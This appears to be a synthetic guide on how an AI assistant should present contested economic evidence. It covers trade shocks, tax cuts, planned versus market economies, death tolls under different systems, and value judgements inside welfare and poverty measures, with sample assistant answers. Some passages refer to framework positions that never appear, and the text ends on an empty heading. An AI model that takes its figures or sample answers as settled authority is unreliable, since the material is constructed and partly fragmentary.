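Standard trade theory predicts that a country gains overall from cheaper foreign goods and that workers in shrinking industries move to growing ones. Critics on the left and the nationalist right expect lasting damage in towns that lose their factories. China's rapid rise as an exporter after 1990, known as the "China shock", let economists test these predictions.

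In a 2013 study, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets. They calculated each area's exposure to Chinese imports from its mix of industries, so a town that made furniture was far more exposed than one that made aircraft. To separate China's part from changes at home that also raise imports, such as a boom in consumer spending, they predicted exposure from Chinese exports to eight other rich countries. An extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. They attributed roughly a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition.

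This is strong evidence that exposed places did worse than other places. It can't show whether the country as a whole lost, because cheaper clothes and components helped people everywhere, and comparing places leaves out a gain they all share. Estimating the national effect requires a model of the whole economy. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro built one and concluded in 2019 that Chinese competition had eliminated about 550,000 manufacturing jobs while raising American welfare by about 0.2%. Simon Galle, Andrés Rodríguez-Clare and Moises Yi also found an average gain, but some groups of workers in their model lost up to five times as much as the average person gained. The size of the national gain is less certain than the local losses because it depends on the models' assumptions.

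In 2025 Autor, Dorn and Hanson, with two colleagues, published a study that followed individual workers until 2019. Total employment in the exposed places more than recovered after 2010, largely because young people and immigrants found jobs in services such as health care, education and retail. Most of the former factory workers stayed where they were and never fully made up their lost earnings. A user told only that the towns recovered will get the wrong idea about the people who lost their jobs.

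Tariffs would not necessarily reverse the damage. The same three economists and Anne Beck studied the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 and found no noticeable rise in employment in the protected industries, while retaliation by other countries reduced employment, mainly in farming. American importers paid nearly the whole cost of those tariffs. The tariffs of 2025 were much larger, and the early research on them dealt mainly with prices. Alberto Cavallo, Paola Llamas and Franco Vazquez tracked prices at large American retailers and estimated that tariffs had added about 0.7 percentage points to consumer prices by that autumn. The effects on employment will take longer to judge because factories take years to build.

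An assistant might write: "Cheaper Chinese imports probably left Americans slightly better off on average, but they did serious and lasting harm to many factory workers in exposed towns. The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 raised costs for Americans without bringing back a noticeable number of jobs. It's too early to be confident about how the 2025 tariffs have affected employment."

### Tax cuts for high earners and companies

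Supporters of these tax cuts predict more work and investment, and eventually higher wages for everyone. Opponents predict that most of the money will stay with the people who receive it.

David Hope and Julian Limberg examined major tax cuts for the rich in 18 wealthy countries between 1965 and 2015. They matched each country that cut taxes with others that had followed a similar path until then, and compared them over the next five years. The top 1%'s share of pre-tax income rose by a little under one percentage point. Growth and unemployment did not change significantly.

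That last finding is weaker than it sounds. Growth varies so much from year to year that a study of a few dozen reforms could easily miss a small effect, and even a small effect on growth would add up over decades. Governments also often cut taxes because of the state of the economy, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Karel Mertens and José Luis Montiel Olea tried to avoid this problem by studying American tax changes since the Second World War that were made for other reasons. They found that cuts in marginal rates, including cuts for the top 1%, raised output in the short run. An assistant that reported only Hope and Limberg would make the case against these cuts look more settled than it is.

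The evidence on company taxes is better, mainly because a reform affects some firms more than others. In 2017 the United States cut its corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick reviewed the results in 2024. Companies with larger tax cuts increased investment more, and total corporate investment rose by about 11%, as supporters had predicted. But the White House had promised households an extra $4,000 to $9,000 a year, and the three economists estimated the long-run gain at less than $1,000 per worker. Corporate tax revenue initially fell by about 40%.

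The average increase in pay doesn't show who received it. Patrick Kennedy and colleagues compared companies that benefited from the lower corporate tax rate with similar companies taxed under different rules. Earnings rose for executives and for the best-paid tenth of each company's staff, with no detectable change for the other 90%.

The design of a tax cut also affects how much investment it produces. A lower rate rewards companies even for factories they built years ago, while an immediate deduction rewards only new purchases, so the deduction produces more investment for each dollar of lost revenue. Congress made the full deduction permanent in July 2025 as part of a wider tax law. The Congressional Budget Office had forecast that the House version of that law would add $2.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. When the office included effects on the economy, the figure rose to $2.8 trillion,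 because higher interest on government debt outweighed the revenue from extra growth. Although this is a forecast, it is consistent with the earlier evidence against the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves.

The assistant could then write: "The 2017 corporate tax cut increased investment, but it raised wages much less than its supporters promised and lost a lot of revenue. Cutting income tax for the rich tends to increase their share of income, and the evidence that it speeds up growth is mixed."

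### Carrying a finding from one case to another

Rent ceilings and minimum wages are both price controls, but evidence about one may not apply to the other. Someone who knew only the research on strict rent control would probably expect moderate minimum wages to destroy a lot of jobs, but most of the evidence suggests they don't. The simple market model predicts the effects of strict rent control and how companies invest after a tax cut well, but it is less accurate about the effects of moderate minimum wages and how easily factory workers find new careers.

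Whether a policy works depends on the details. A cap of 1.6% and a cap of 8.8% are both called rent control. France's rent caps help low-income households in Seine-Saint-Denis, but IPP found that in Paris they do more for tenants who are fairly well off. Measured by total employment, the towns in the China shock studies look badly damaged in 2010 and recovered in 2019, but the earnings of the people who lost their jobs never recovered. When a user asks whether a policy "works", the assistant should specify the strength of the policy, the place, the period and the outcome it is reporting.

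The four summaries don't settle how anyone should vote. San Francisco's law helped people who already lived there at the expense of people who came later, and a more precise estimate of the rent increase wouldn't show how much weight each group should get. Kholodilin, whose review is mostly unfavorable to rent control, similarly says that some people will welcome its effects on home ownership and inequality and others will not.

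## Comparing capitalist and socialist economies

Evidence about whole economic systems is much scarcer than evidence about minimum wages. Cengiz and his co-authors studied 138 minimum wage increases. *The growth consequences of socialism* (Bergh, Bjørnskov and Kouba, 2025) found 22 developing countries that had switched to a planned economy since 1950 and had enough data. Those 22 cases also aren't independent of each other, since most switched in the 1960s and 1970s, and ten left socialism because the Soviet Union collapsed.

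### Which countries count

Bergh and colleagues define socialism as almost complete state ownership of the means of production, run by a central plan, and they classify countries by what their governments did. Classifying countries by their constitutions instead would count Portugal and India as socialist today. Both methods classify about 1,500 country-years as socialist, but they give different results for more than 900 others.

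The Soviet Union plainly counts as socialist under the stricter definition, and Sweden doesn't. Sweden taxes and spends heavily, but private owners run most of its firms and its prices move with supply and demand. We therefore can't treat Soviet shortages as evidence against Swedish child benefit, or Swedish prosperity as evidence for central planning. China, whose classification is disputed, never changes category in this dataset, so neither its famine nor its boom accounts for the result.

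On average, the countries that adopted planning grew about 2 to 2.5 percentage points a year more slowly than comparable countries. Over a typical spell of 15 years, growing two points a year more slowly leaves income per head about a quarter lower than it would have been.

War probably caused some of that loss. Angola adopted planning just as its civil war began, with the Soviet Union and Cuba backing one side and the United States and South Africa the other. Ethiopia, Mozambique and Nicaragua also fought wars in their socialist years, and the main estimates don't control for war. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if a similar neighbour of each country had turned socialist. Among developing countries, the neighbours' growth was also about one point lower, though the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Dictatorship is less of a problem for the comparison,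 because most of the non-socialist countries in it had bad governments too.

### What Mises, Lange and Hayek predicted

Economists argued about planning long before they had data on it. In 1920 Mises claimed that socialist planners could not calculate which projects made the best use of resources. He argued that if the state owns every steel mill, nobody buys or sells steel mills, so they have no market price. Without such prices, a planner can't tell whether a tunnel through a mountain or a longer railway around it would use up less of what people value.

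The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find prices by trial and error. It would announce a price for steel and tell managers to expand output until one more tonne cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would raise the price if steel ran short and lower it if steel piled up. Hayek answered that the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A foreman knows which machine is about to fail and a shopkeeper knows what customers have stopped buying, and much of this is out of date before any board can collect it.

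An assistant can check Mises and Hayek's arguments against the record. If they were right, planned economies should have shortages and gluts side by side, get little output from their investment, and be slow to introduce new products. Lange's scheme should avoid most of these problems, but no government ever ran it in full. The Soviet record tests planning as it existed, with output targets and with prices that officials seldom changed.

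The chronic shortages came with gluts, as Mises and Hayek would have expected. In *Falling Behind*, Sleifer (2003) cites the Hungarian economist János Kornai's example of a factory that meets its target for total output by making far too many green dresses and too few blue ones. Managers also had reason to mislead the planners. Bergh and colleagues explain that state firms competed for resources from the centre rather than for customers, so they gained by overstating their costs.

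Other evidence fits the critics' case less well. Mises's strongest claim, that rational planning was impossible, is hard to reconcile with an economy that ran for six decades and built nuclear reactors, although his defenders say Soviet planners could copy prices from abroad. According to the blog Nintil, the economist Peter Murrell reviewed studies of how much output the Soviet Union lost by misallocating resources. One found that matching American efficiency would have added only 2% to output, and the highest estimate for the Soviet Union was 10%. Such studies capture little of the loss from products that nobody invented, so most of the damage may have built up slowly through weak innovation and poor investment.

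### Germany and Korea

Divided countries are the closest thing to an experiment. Income per head in what became East Germany was 103% of the western level before the war, according to Sleifer, and 31% in 1991. Industrial output per worker fell from 91% to 31% of the western level over roughly the same period.

The 1991 figure exaggerates the effect of planning, because eastern output had collapsed during the turmoil of reunification. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) describes other disadvantages East Germany had. The Allies drew the border along old state and provincial lines, and the populations on either side already differed. In 1925 the share of blue-collar workers was 35.6% in the western counties and 11.8 percentage points higher in the eastern ones, and in December 1924 the Communist vote was nearly twice as high in the east. The Soviet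 occupiers dismantled factories. About a fifth of the population then moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, including some of the most skilled and educated, according to the American Economic Association's *The enduring effect of communism* (2020).

These objections rule out a precise estimate, but the comparison still counts against the East German economy. Before the war, the region was about as rich as the west and had more manufacturing. The emigration was also partly a result of the system. In 1958 the ruling party predicted that consumption would overtake West Germany's by 1961, and Berghoff and Balbier's *The East German Economy, 1945–2010* counts that failed promise among the main reasons people left. Becker and colleagues, who are the most cautious about the experiment, still describe westerners as "immensely better off" by the end of the 1980s in income and life expectancy.

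Starting conditions in Korea favoured the socialist North. At partition in 1945 it had most of the peninsula's heavy industry and nearly all its large hydroelectric plants. The war of 1950 to 1953 devastated both halves, and the North kept pace with the South for perhaps two decades. The Bank of Korea now estimates the North's income per head at less than 4% of the South's. The figure is rough, but no plausible error would close the gap. The North also suffered a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people.

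Dictatorship alone can't explain the difference, since South Korea also had authoritarian governments for most of the period before 1987. North Korea's isolation, its huge army and the loss of Soviet aid explain some of it. The South's government also intervened heavily in the economy. Under Park Chung Hee, it took over the banks in the 1960s and steered cheap credit to firms that met export targets. The comparison is very strong evidence against the North's kind of planning, but supporters of industrial policy can cite the South's success as fairly as supporters of markets can.

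### Soviet growth

Soviet growth looks good or bad depending on the years and the comparison. Allen, in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, concludes that among developing economies only Japan clearly outperformed the Soviet Union in growth of income per head from 1928 to 1970. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, find that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after controlling for investment and human capital.

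Both findings can be true. Easterly and Fischer cover a later period and compare each country's growth with what it put in. Soviet investment was enormous, so the Soviet Union could grow at a middling rate and still rank last on this measure. An assistant that shortened their result to "the slowest growth in the world" would misreport it.

Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, later found an error in Easterly and Fischer's analysis of why Soviet growth slowed, and correcting it changed the results substantially. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism but said a modified model still supported their explanation. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, explains that the worldwide ranking came from a separate regression.

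Allen's case for the early plans rests on a simulation with about fifty equations. Soviet output was 201 billion roubles in 1928 and 345 billion in 1939, at 1937 prices. Allen first simulated an economy that invested as the Soviet Union had in the 1920s and hired workers only when it was profitable, and output reached 241 billion. Shifting investment to heavy industry raised that to 290 billion. Letting factories hire more workers than was profitable, which put idle farm labour to work, raised it to 348 billion. Forcing peasants into collective farms added only another 5%, so Allen concludes that collectivisation was a human catastrophe that brought little economic benefit at most.

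This model depends heavily on the assumption that farms had more workers than they needed. *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2024) shows how large the potential gain was. In 1928 agriculture employed 87% of workers and produced 48% of output. Moving a tenth of the workforce from agriculture into other sectors would therefore have raised output by about a third, even if productivity in each sector had stayed the same. Any government that moved people out of farming could have achieved much of this growth.

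Most of the models they review find that Stalin's economy did no better than it would have if tsarist trends had continued, and worse than it would have on Japan's path. One exception, a forecast of Russia without the 1917 revolution, generally gives a lower income in the 1930s than the Soviet Union reached, but this result depends on the method. Other historians dispute Allen's finding that consumption rose by about a quarter in the 1930s. The outcome of the debate depends on what Russia would otherwise have become, and Allen thinks India or Latin America is a better guide to that than Japan.

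The Soviet decline is less disputed. Growth in income per head fell from 3.4% a year in the 1950s to 0.7% in the 1980s. Easterly and Fischer attribute the slowdown to a low elasticity of substitution, meaning that machines could not easily replace workers. A second lathe adds little if nobody is free to operate it. Once the spare farm labour ran out, additional investment produced less and less. By 1985, 12% of jobs on the main shift in Soviet factories were vacant, up from 1% in 1960.

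Allen doubts that Soviet machines were so different. In his account, the planners wasted investment on refurbishing old factories and developing Siberia, and the arms race drew researchers away from civilian work. He says managers carried out the plans, but the plans no longer made sense. Allen reads Soviet history more favourably than Hayek does, but he comes close to Hayek's conclusion, because he thinks the great virtue of a market may be that no single person has to find the answer to every new problem.

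### China before and after 1978

China's economy grew under Mao. *The Political Development Cycle* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2023) reports that output per head rose 3.6% a year between 1953 and 1978, though it warns that the statistics are uncertain, especially for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt at rapid industrialisation. Life expectancy also rose a great deal. But after 25 years of industrialisation, about 75% of workers were still in farming, down from 83%.

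The researchers built a model of the economy and ran it under different policies. In the model, the economy would have done better than it actually did under either the Maoist programme or the more pragmatic one favoured by Mao's rivals, if the party had carried it out consistently. Applying the post-1978 reforms from 1958 would have done substantially better than both. These results depend on the model, but more direct evidence also favours the reforms. After 1978 the government let households farm their own plots and sell what they grew above a quota. Justin Yifu Lin estimated in 1992 that this change accounted for about half of the growth in crop output up to 1984. *The Economy of People’s Republic of China from 1953* (2015), by the same team as the modelling study, links later gains to more competition and to price and housing reforms.

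After China's market reforms, income per head grew by more than 6% a year for about three decades, even on sceptical estimates. Comparing the periods before and after the reforms is useful because the country, the ruling party and the absence of elections stayed the same while the economic rules changed. Defenders of the earlier period can reply that the reformers inherited a workforce that Mao's government had taught to read and kept fairly healthy. The state also kept ownership of the land, the big banks and many large firms. China's record favours markets over comprehensive planning, but it doesn't show that a government should withdraw from the economy.

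### What happened after planning ended

The post-communist transition is also awkward for advocates of markets. Life expectancy for Russian men fell from about 64 years in 1990 to less than 58 in 1994, a drop with few precedents in peacetime. UNICEF later estimated about three million excess deaths in the post-communist countries during the 1990s.

In a 2009 study in *The Lancet*, David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee associated mass privatisation in post-communist countries with a 12.8% rise in death rates among working-age men. They defined mass privatisation as the transfer of at least a quarter of large state firms to private owners within two years. They thought sudden unemployment caused much of the rise, because Soviet firms had also provided clinics and housing.

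John Earle and Scott Gehlbach reanalysed the data and found that the association between privatisation and higher mortality was not robust. It disappeared if they measured privatisation differently, allowed a short delay before the policy affected deaths, or took account of each country's existing trend. They also found no sign that mortality rose more in Russian regions with more privatisation. The Czech Republic doesn't fit the pattern either, because its death rates fell while it privatised by voucher on a large scale. Belarus privatised very little, but its men still died younger. However, a later study of Russian towns that depended on a few employers found that working-age men were about 13% more likely to die where privatisation had been fast, so the question is still open.

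Alcohol explains part of the mortality crisis of the early 1990s. Male life expectancy in the Soviet Union had been falling since the late 1960s. Zhuravskaya and colleagues report one estimate that Mikhail Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign saved about 400,000 lives between 1985 and 1988. They also cite evidence that the end of the campaign was at least partly responsible for the deaths of the early 1990s. Some of the men who died in 1993 would have died sooner without the campaign, so a comparison that starts in 1987 makes the market reforms look worse than they were.

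The transition also did a lot of economic damage. Bergh and colleagues estimate that annual growth in the former Soviet sphere was 3.9 percentage points lower for the first five years after socialism. Critics of socialism can blame planning for leaving behind factories whose products nobody wanted, and critics of capitalism can blame reformers for choosing to close them all at once. An assistant should give the size of the slump and say that economists haven't settled how to divide the blame.

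### The Washington Consensus

In 1989 the economist John Williamson listed ten reforms for Latin America that he thought officials in Washington agreed on, including smaller deficits, freer trade and privatisation. The list became known as the Washington Consensus, and for years the results embarrassed its supporters. Latin America grew slowly in the 1990s despite extensive reform, and much of Africa did worse, while China grew very fast without following the list.

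William Easterly, who had been disappointed by the reforms, revisited them with later data in a 2019 paper, *In Search of Reforms for Growth*. He found that very bad policies, such as runaway inflation and wildly overvalued currencies, had become much rarer by the 2000s, and that growth had recovered in Africa and Latin America. Countries that moved away from these extremes tended to grow faster. Easterly concluded that the earlier verdict of failure looked premature, but he did not claim that the reforms had caused the recovery.

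In *The Washington Consensus Works* (2021), Kevin and Robin Grier searched 141 countries for large, lasting jumps in an index of economic freedom and found 49. Ten years later, the reforming countries were about 16% richer per head than similar countries that had not reformed, or roughly 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year.

That is a substantial gain, but the method may overstate it. The 49 cases include only lasting jumps, so they may leave out failed reforms that governments reversed in a crisis. The index also averages scores for low inflation, open trade, secure property and small government, so it can't show which of them helped. Denmark scores well on such indexes despite its high taxes. A supporter of the welfare state could accept the finding as evidence for low inflation and open trade without wanting a smaller government.

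### Counting the dead

Users also ask how many people each system has killed. The best-known estimate for communism comes from *The Black Book of Communism*, a 1997 collection by French historians. In his introduction, the editor, Stéphane Courtois, put the total at close to 100 million, including 65 million in China and 20 million in the Soviet Union. Two of the main contributors, Nicolas Werth and Jean-Louis Margolin, publicly objected that Courtois was too anxious to reach 100 million. Werth put the Soviet figure at about 15 million. Neither disputed that communist governments had killed people on an immense scale.

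Estimates of the death toll under Stalin depend heavily on which deaths they include. Zhuravskaya and colleagues compiled estimates for 1922 to 1952, excluding the Second World War. The secret police executed about 1 million people for political reasons. Adding deaths in the Gulag camps brings the figure to 2.6 million. Adding the famine of 1932–33 brings it to 10.5 million, with a range of 7.6 to 13.4 million because estimates of the famine vary, and the famine of 1946 raises the central figure to 11.7 million. A further 800,000 or more prisoners died shortly after the camps released them as too ill to work. It would be a serious mistake to quote their table's grand total of 48 million as a death toll, because it includes 13 million people whom courts fined or sentenced to correctional labour.

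Someone who counts only deliberate killing will stop at or soon after the first figure. Most historians also hold Stalin's government responsible for the famine deaths of 1932–33, although they disagree about whether it meant people to starve. Allen estimates that about as many calories were available per person in 1932 as in 1929, a year without famine. If that is right, people starved because of how the state distributed food, which is a strong reason to include their deaths in any count that covers the results of policy. The famine of 1921–22 killed perhaps five million more. The table omits it because Stalin was not yet party leader, but a count for socialism as a system would have to consider it.

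In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen compared the deaths from China's famine with deaths India failed to prevent. India's death rate in the 1980s was about 12 per thousand, and China's was about 7. In India's population of 780 million, that difference meant 3.9 million extra deaths a year. At that rate, ordinary poverty and poor health care in India would have caused about as many deaths in eight years as China's famine, whose toll Drèze and Sen put at up to 30 million. They also argued that India had avoided famine since independence because newspapers and opposition parties would not have let a government ignore one. China had no such newspapers or opposition parties, and officials concealed the famine.

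Some critics of capitalism compare India's death rate with China's and blame capitalism for India's extra deaths. India at the time had five-year plans, large state industries and licences for private investment, so it is a doubtful example of capitalism. The number of extra deaths also depends on which country India is compared with. China had an unusually low death rate for a poor country, and a comparison with Pakistan would have produced a much smaller number. Anyone who counts India's extra deaths relative to China should also count the ordinary deaths that Mao's China would have avoided with Taiwan's death rate.

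In 2022 and 2023, Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel estimated excess deaths in colonial India using two baselines. The death rate there rose from about 37 per thousand in the 1880s to 44 in the 1910s. Taking the 1880s rate as normal, they calculated about 50 million excess deaths between 1891 and 1920. Using the death rate of England in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, about 27 per thousand, they calculated 165 million between 1881 and 1920. They publicly settled on around 100 million.

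India had roughly 280 million people, so each extra death per thousand per year adds about 11 million to a forty-year total, and the result depends mostly on the choice of baseline. Nobody has good mortality data for India before British rule, and early modern England is a questionable stand-in. The death rate of the 1910s also includes deaths from the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed at least 12 million people in India. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy replied that India's famines owed more to its climate and poor transport than to colonial policy. Sullivan and Hickel have a stronger case on particular famines. In 1876–78, for example, officials kept relief wages very low and let merchants export grain while millions starved, partly because they believed markets should be left alone.

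An assistant can guard against bias here by writing down one rule for which deaths to count before it adds any up, then applying that rule to both sides. The table shows some of the deaths each possible rule would include.

| Rule | Under socialist governments | Under capitalist governments or empires |
|---|---|---|
| Killings that the state ordered or organised | Stalin's executions; the Khmer Rouge's killings in Cambodia | Indonesia's massacres of suspected communists, 1965–66 |
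| Famines that policy caused or made worse | Soviet Union, 1932–33; China, 1959–61 | Ireland, 1840s; India, 1876–78; Bengal, 1943 |
| Deaths that better public services would have prevented | Rising male mortality in the late Soviet Union | Untreated illness among poor people without health care |
| Deaths above a chosen baseline | North Korea measured against South Korea | British India measured against its own rate in the 1880s |

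People often apply different rules to the two systems without noticing. Someone may attribute the Chinese famine to socialism because government policy caused it, but blame the Bengal famine on the war. Someone else may count every preventable death in a market economy but only executions in a planned one. Even under a single rule, the totals can be lopsided. The Chinese famine was probably the deadliest in recorded history, so Mao's government will have a very high death toll under any rule that includes famines caused by policy.

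The collective farms and grain seizures were economic policies, so the famines they caused belong in any assessment of that kind of socialism. The executions of 1937 are evidence more about dictatorship than about an economic system, and so are the Indonesian massacres. When a user asks how many people communism killed, the assistant should list the main events with a range for each, give the total that each way of counting produces, and add that tens of millions died by any count that includes famines caused by policy.

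### How confident an assistant can be

An assistant can say with high confidence that comprehensive central planning, with nearly all production in state hands, left people much poorer than a market economy would have. The evidence from Germany, Korea, the 22 developing countries and China's own reforms supports this conclusion, and the weaknesses of these comparisons differ enough that no single flaw explains all the results. The assistant can be equally confident that planned economies had chronic shortages and that forced collectivisation was responsible for famine on an enormous scale. If the user asked only about planning, adding "but capitalism has problems too" would be false balance.

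An assistant should express medium confidence in the estimate that planning reduced developing countries' annual growth by about two percentage points, since war may account for some of the reduction. It should also express medium confidence that lasting market reforms usually raise incomes within a decade. Planning probably could raise output quickly in a poor country with spare farm labour, but the evidence that it did this better than the alternatives is weak.

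An AI assistant should have low confidence in any answer about what Russia would have become without the revolution, how many of the deaths of the 1990s were due to privatisation, or whether Lange's market socialism could work. It should also have low confidence in any single death toll for capitalism or socialism.

Comparisons between capitalist and socialist economies don't show whether Sweden or the United States does better, because both are market economies. A user who wants to know whether higher taxes and a larger welfare state make people better off needs evidence from countries like these, not from East Germany.

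## Value judgements inside measures of welfare

In a 2016 study using figures from the mid-2000s, Charles Jones and Peter Klenow found that French income per head was 67% of the American level. When they also counted France's longer lives, greater leisure and more equal consumption, the figure rose to 92%. Two people could accept every statistic in the study and still disagree about which figure to use when comparing how well off the two countries are.

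An assistant that takes the fourth position, stating the value criterion first, might write, "If only average income matters, the United States is well ahead of France. If long lives and free time matter too, the gap is small." Unlike a restrained assistant, it gives a verdict for each criterion, and the user chooses the criterion. It could also ask her which criterion she means, though someone who wanted a quick table will probably tolerate one such question but not six.

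### Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

In 1932 Lionel Robbins, an economist at the London School of Economics, made the classic argument for separating the two steps. Many economists of his day argued that science supported taxing the rich to help the poor. They said an extra pound brings less satisfaction the more pounds a person already has, so moving one from a rich man to a poor man raises total satisfaction. Robbins replied that a person's choices show which of two things he prefers, but no observation shows whether the poor man's gain is larger than the rich man's loss.

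In a 1938 article, Lionel Robbins retold the story of an official who explained to a Brahmin that everyone's happiness should count equally. The Brahmin answered that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathise with this view, but he knew of no experiment that could refute it. He preferred to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction and thought economists should admit that this was an ethical assumption.

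The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought economists were comparing the wrong thing, and in a 1979 lecture he proposed comparing what people are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities. A woman who uses a wheelchair may need more money than her neighbour to get to the same job, so the two can have equal incomes but unequal capabilities. A person who is fasting eats as little as one who is starving, but the person who is fasting could choose to eat.

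Satisfaction is misleading in another way, because people get used to deprivation. Sen often cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta in which nearly half the widowers, but hardly any of the widows, described their health as poor or indifferent, although the widows were more deprived. His capability approach also requires a value judgement, because somebody has to decide which capabilities count. Sen declined to draw up a fixed list, but the philosopher Martha Nussbaum published one with ten entries.

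### Moving the value into an if-clause

Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls "long commutes lower well-being" a mixed claim. It is an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation, but the definition of at least one of its variables depends on a value judgement. "Socialism left people worse off" is also a mixed claim, unlike a claim about tonnes of steel produced.

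The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted scientists to keep such judgements out of their findings by rewriting mixed claims as conditionals. One of Alexandrova's examples is that if well-being means functioning well in many areas over a whole life, happiness can interfere with it. A scientist can test that conditional without taking a view on what well-being is. An assistant that states its criterion first follows Nagel's recommendation.

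Alexandrova thinks this doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to choose the if-clauses. Nobody can cover them all, since people have also understood well-being as knowledge of God or as a meditative state. Using the community's standards doesn't help if its members disagree. She also doesn't want scientists to leave the choice to philosophers, because value questions keep coming up during research and researchers learn things that bear on them. For example, psychologists who had seen what institutions did to orphans had good reason to make attachment part of a child's well-being.

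The point about choosing if-clauses applies fully to an assistant. If it offers "if average income matters" and "if equality matters" but never "if living by God's law matters", it has made a selection, and a devout user may notice. Its position is still easier than a scientist's, because a scientist has to choose a measure before collecting data, while an assistant's user can reply that she judges by different criteria.

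Alexandrova worries especially that researchers may impose an idea of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, or may fail to notice that they have made a value judgement at all. Stating the criterion deals mainly with the second danger. She proposes that researchers state their value assumptions, check whether the finding holds under rival ones, and, if it doesn't, let the people affected help choose the measure. Britain's Office for National Statistics did something like this between 2010 and 2012, when it asked the public what its measure of national well-being should include. An assistant can't consult the public while writing a reply, but it can take the first two steps.

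### GDP per head and willingness to pay

GDP per head is the market value of what a country produces divided by its population, so an extra $1,000 for a billionaire cancels the loss of $1,000 by a cleaner. GDP also leaves out leisure and most unpaid work. If two neighbours who look after their own children start paying each other to do it, GDP rises, although the same adults are doing the same amount of childcare. If everyone in a country chooses to work a tenth less and produces a tenth less, the country looks a tenth poorer. Statisticians can include free time in a measure of welfare, as Jones and Klenow did, but they then have to decide what an hour of it is worth.

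Cost-benefit analysis usually values the effects of a project by what people would pay to have or avoid them. Suppose a noisy road must go through one of two districts. In the richer one, 100 households would each pay £5,000 to avoid it, or £500,000 in total. In the poorer one, 300 households would each pay £1,000, or £300,000 in total. If building costs are equal, the analysis favours routing the road through the poorer district, where it would disturb three times as many homes. Those families may hate noise just as much, but they have less money to spend on avoiding it.

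Economists adopted this kind of test partly in response to Robbins. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks suggested approving a change if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, which seemed to avoid comparing people's satisfaction. But the test doesn't require the winners to pay. If they don't, calling the change an improvement means counting a pound the same for everyone, as GDP does. People who use the method every day can forget this, and Alexandrova repeats a British Treasury economist's remark to a civil servant that "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

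### The price of a year of life

The Human Development Index contains an exchange rate between income and life expectancy. Since 2010 the United Nations has calculated the index as the geometric mean of three scores, for health, education and income. The health score is (*L* − 20)/65, where *L* is life expectancy in years. The income score rises with the logarithm of income per head *Y*, from zero at $100 to one at $75,000.

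Because the three scores are multiplied together, a country can make up for a shorter life expectancy with a higher income. The extra income per head that raises the index as much as one more year of life is approximately

*Y* × ln(*Y*/100) / (*L* − 20).

In a country with an income of $1,000 a head and a life expectancy of 60, the index values an extra year of life at about $58 of annual income per head. In a country with an income of $50,000 a head and a life expectancy of 80, the figure is about $5,200, roughly 90 times as much. A health minister in the poorer country who judged by the index alone would therefore reject a plan that lengthened the average life by a year at an annual cost of $60 a head.

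The economist Martin Ravallion criticised these trade-offs in 2012. The index's defenders can fairly reply that $58 means far more to a poor family than to a rich one, which is why the index uses a logarithm. But even as a share of income, the price is higher in the richer country, at about 10% against 6%.

### Where to draw a poverty line

A poverty rate is the share of people below a line. If the line is $3 a day, a rise from $2.90 to $3.10 counts as an escape from poverty, while a rise from $1 to $2.90 doesn't change the rate. Choosing where to set the line is also a value judgement.

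In June 2025 the World Bank raised its line for extreme poverty from $2.15 a day to $3.00. These are international dollars, which adjust for price differences so that one buys about as much in any country as a dollar buys in the United States. The change helped raise the number of people counted as extremely poor in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) explains that the line follows the poverty lines that poor countries set for themselves. The Bank took the median of 23 of these lines, Burkina Faso's $3.04, and rounded it. Several poor countries had recently improved their household surveys, found more consumption than before, and raised their own lines to match.

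Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) calculates how much difference this made. If the Bank had only adjusted the line for inflation, it would have been $2.38, and the count of poor people in 2024 would have been about 540 million. At $3, the count was 817 million. In the same update, better surveys, especially in India, and new price data showed that people at the edge of the world's poorest tenth could buy 16% more than previously estimated. A user who saw only the higher count would think the world had become poorer, even though the estimated incomes of the poor had risen.

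The revision also made past progress look larger, because it raised the poverty rate for 1990 by 6 percentage points and the rate for 2022 by only 1.5. The World Bank's *Poverty* now gives about 2.3 billion people in extreme poverty in 1990 and 811 million in 2026. At $8.30 a day, the Bank's line for upper-middle-income countries, the number of poor people rose slightly, from 3.7 billion in 1990 to 3.8 billion in 2022. Because world population also grew, the share below $8.30 fell from about 70% to just under half. At $30 a day, which is close to the British poverty line, about 80% of the world is poor.

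Michail Moatsos, an economic historian, argues against the Bank's method in The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (2025). In 2016, a commission under Tony Atkinson, an economist who studied inequality, had advised the Bank to leave its poverty line alone until 2030 and to publish a second measure based on the cost of basic needs. The Bank declined, partly because it did not want to tell countries how to define poverty. Moatsos points to the Bank's poverty rates for India in 2011, which it has published as 23%, 16% and 27% as it changed its prices, its line and its way of measuring consumption.

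The Bank and the commission disagree partly about values. The Bank defers to each government's judgement of what its people need when it sets its line, whereas a basic-needs line would apply one standard of need to everyone. An assistant that reports a poverty rate should therefore state the line used, and give both the number and the share of people below it.

### Two centuries of poverty

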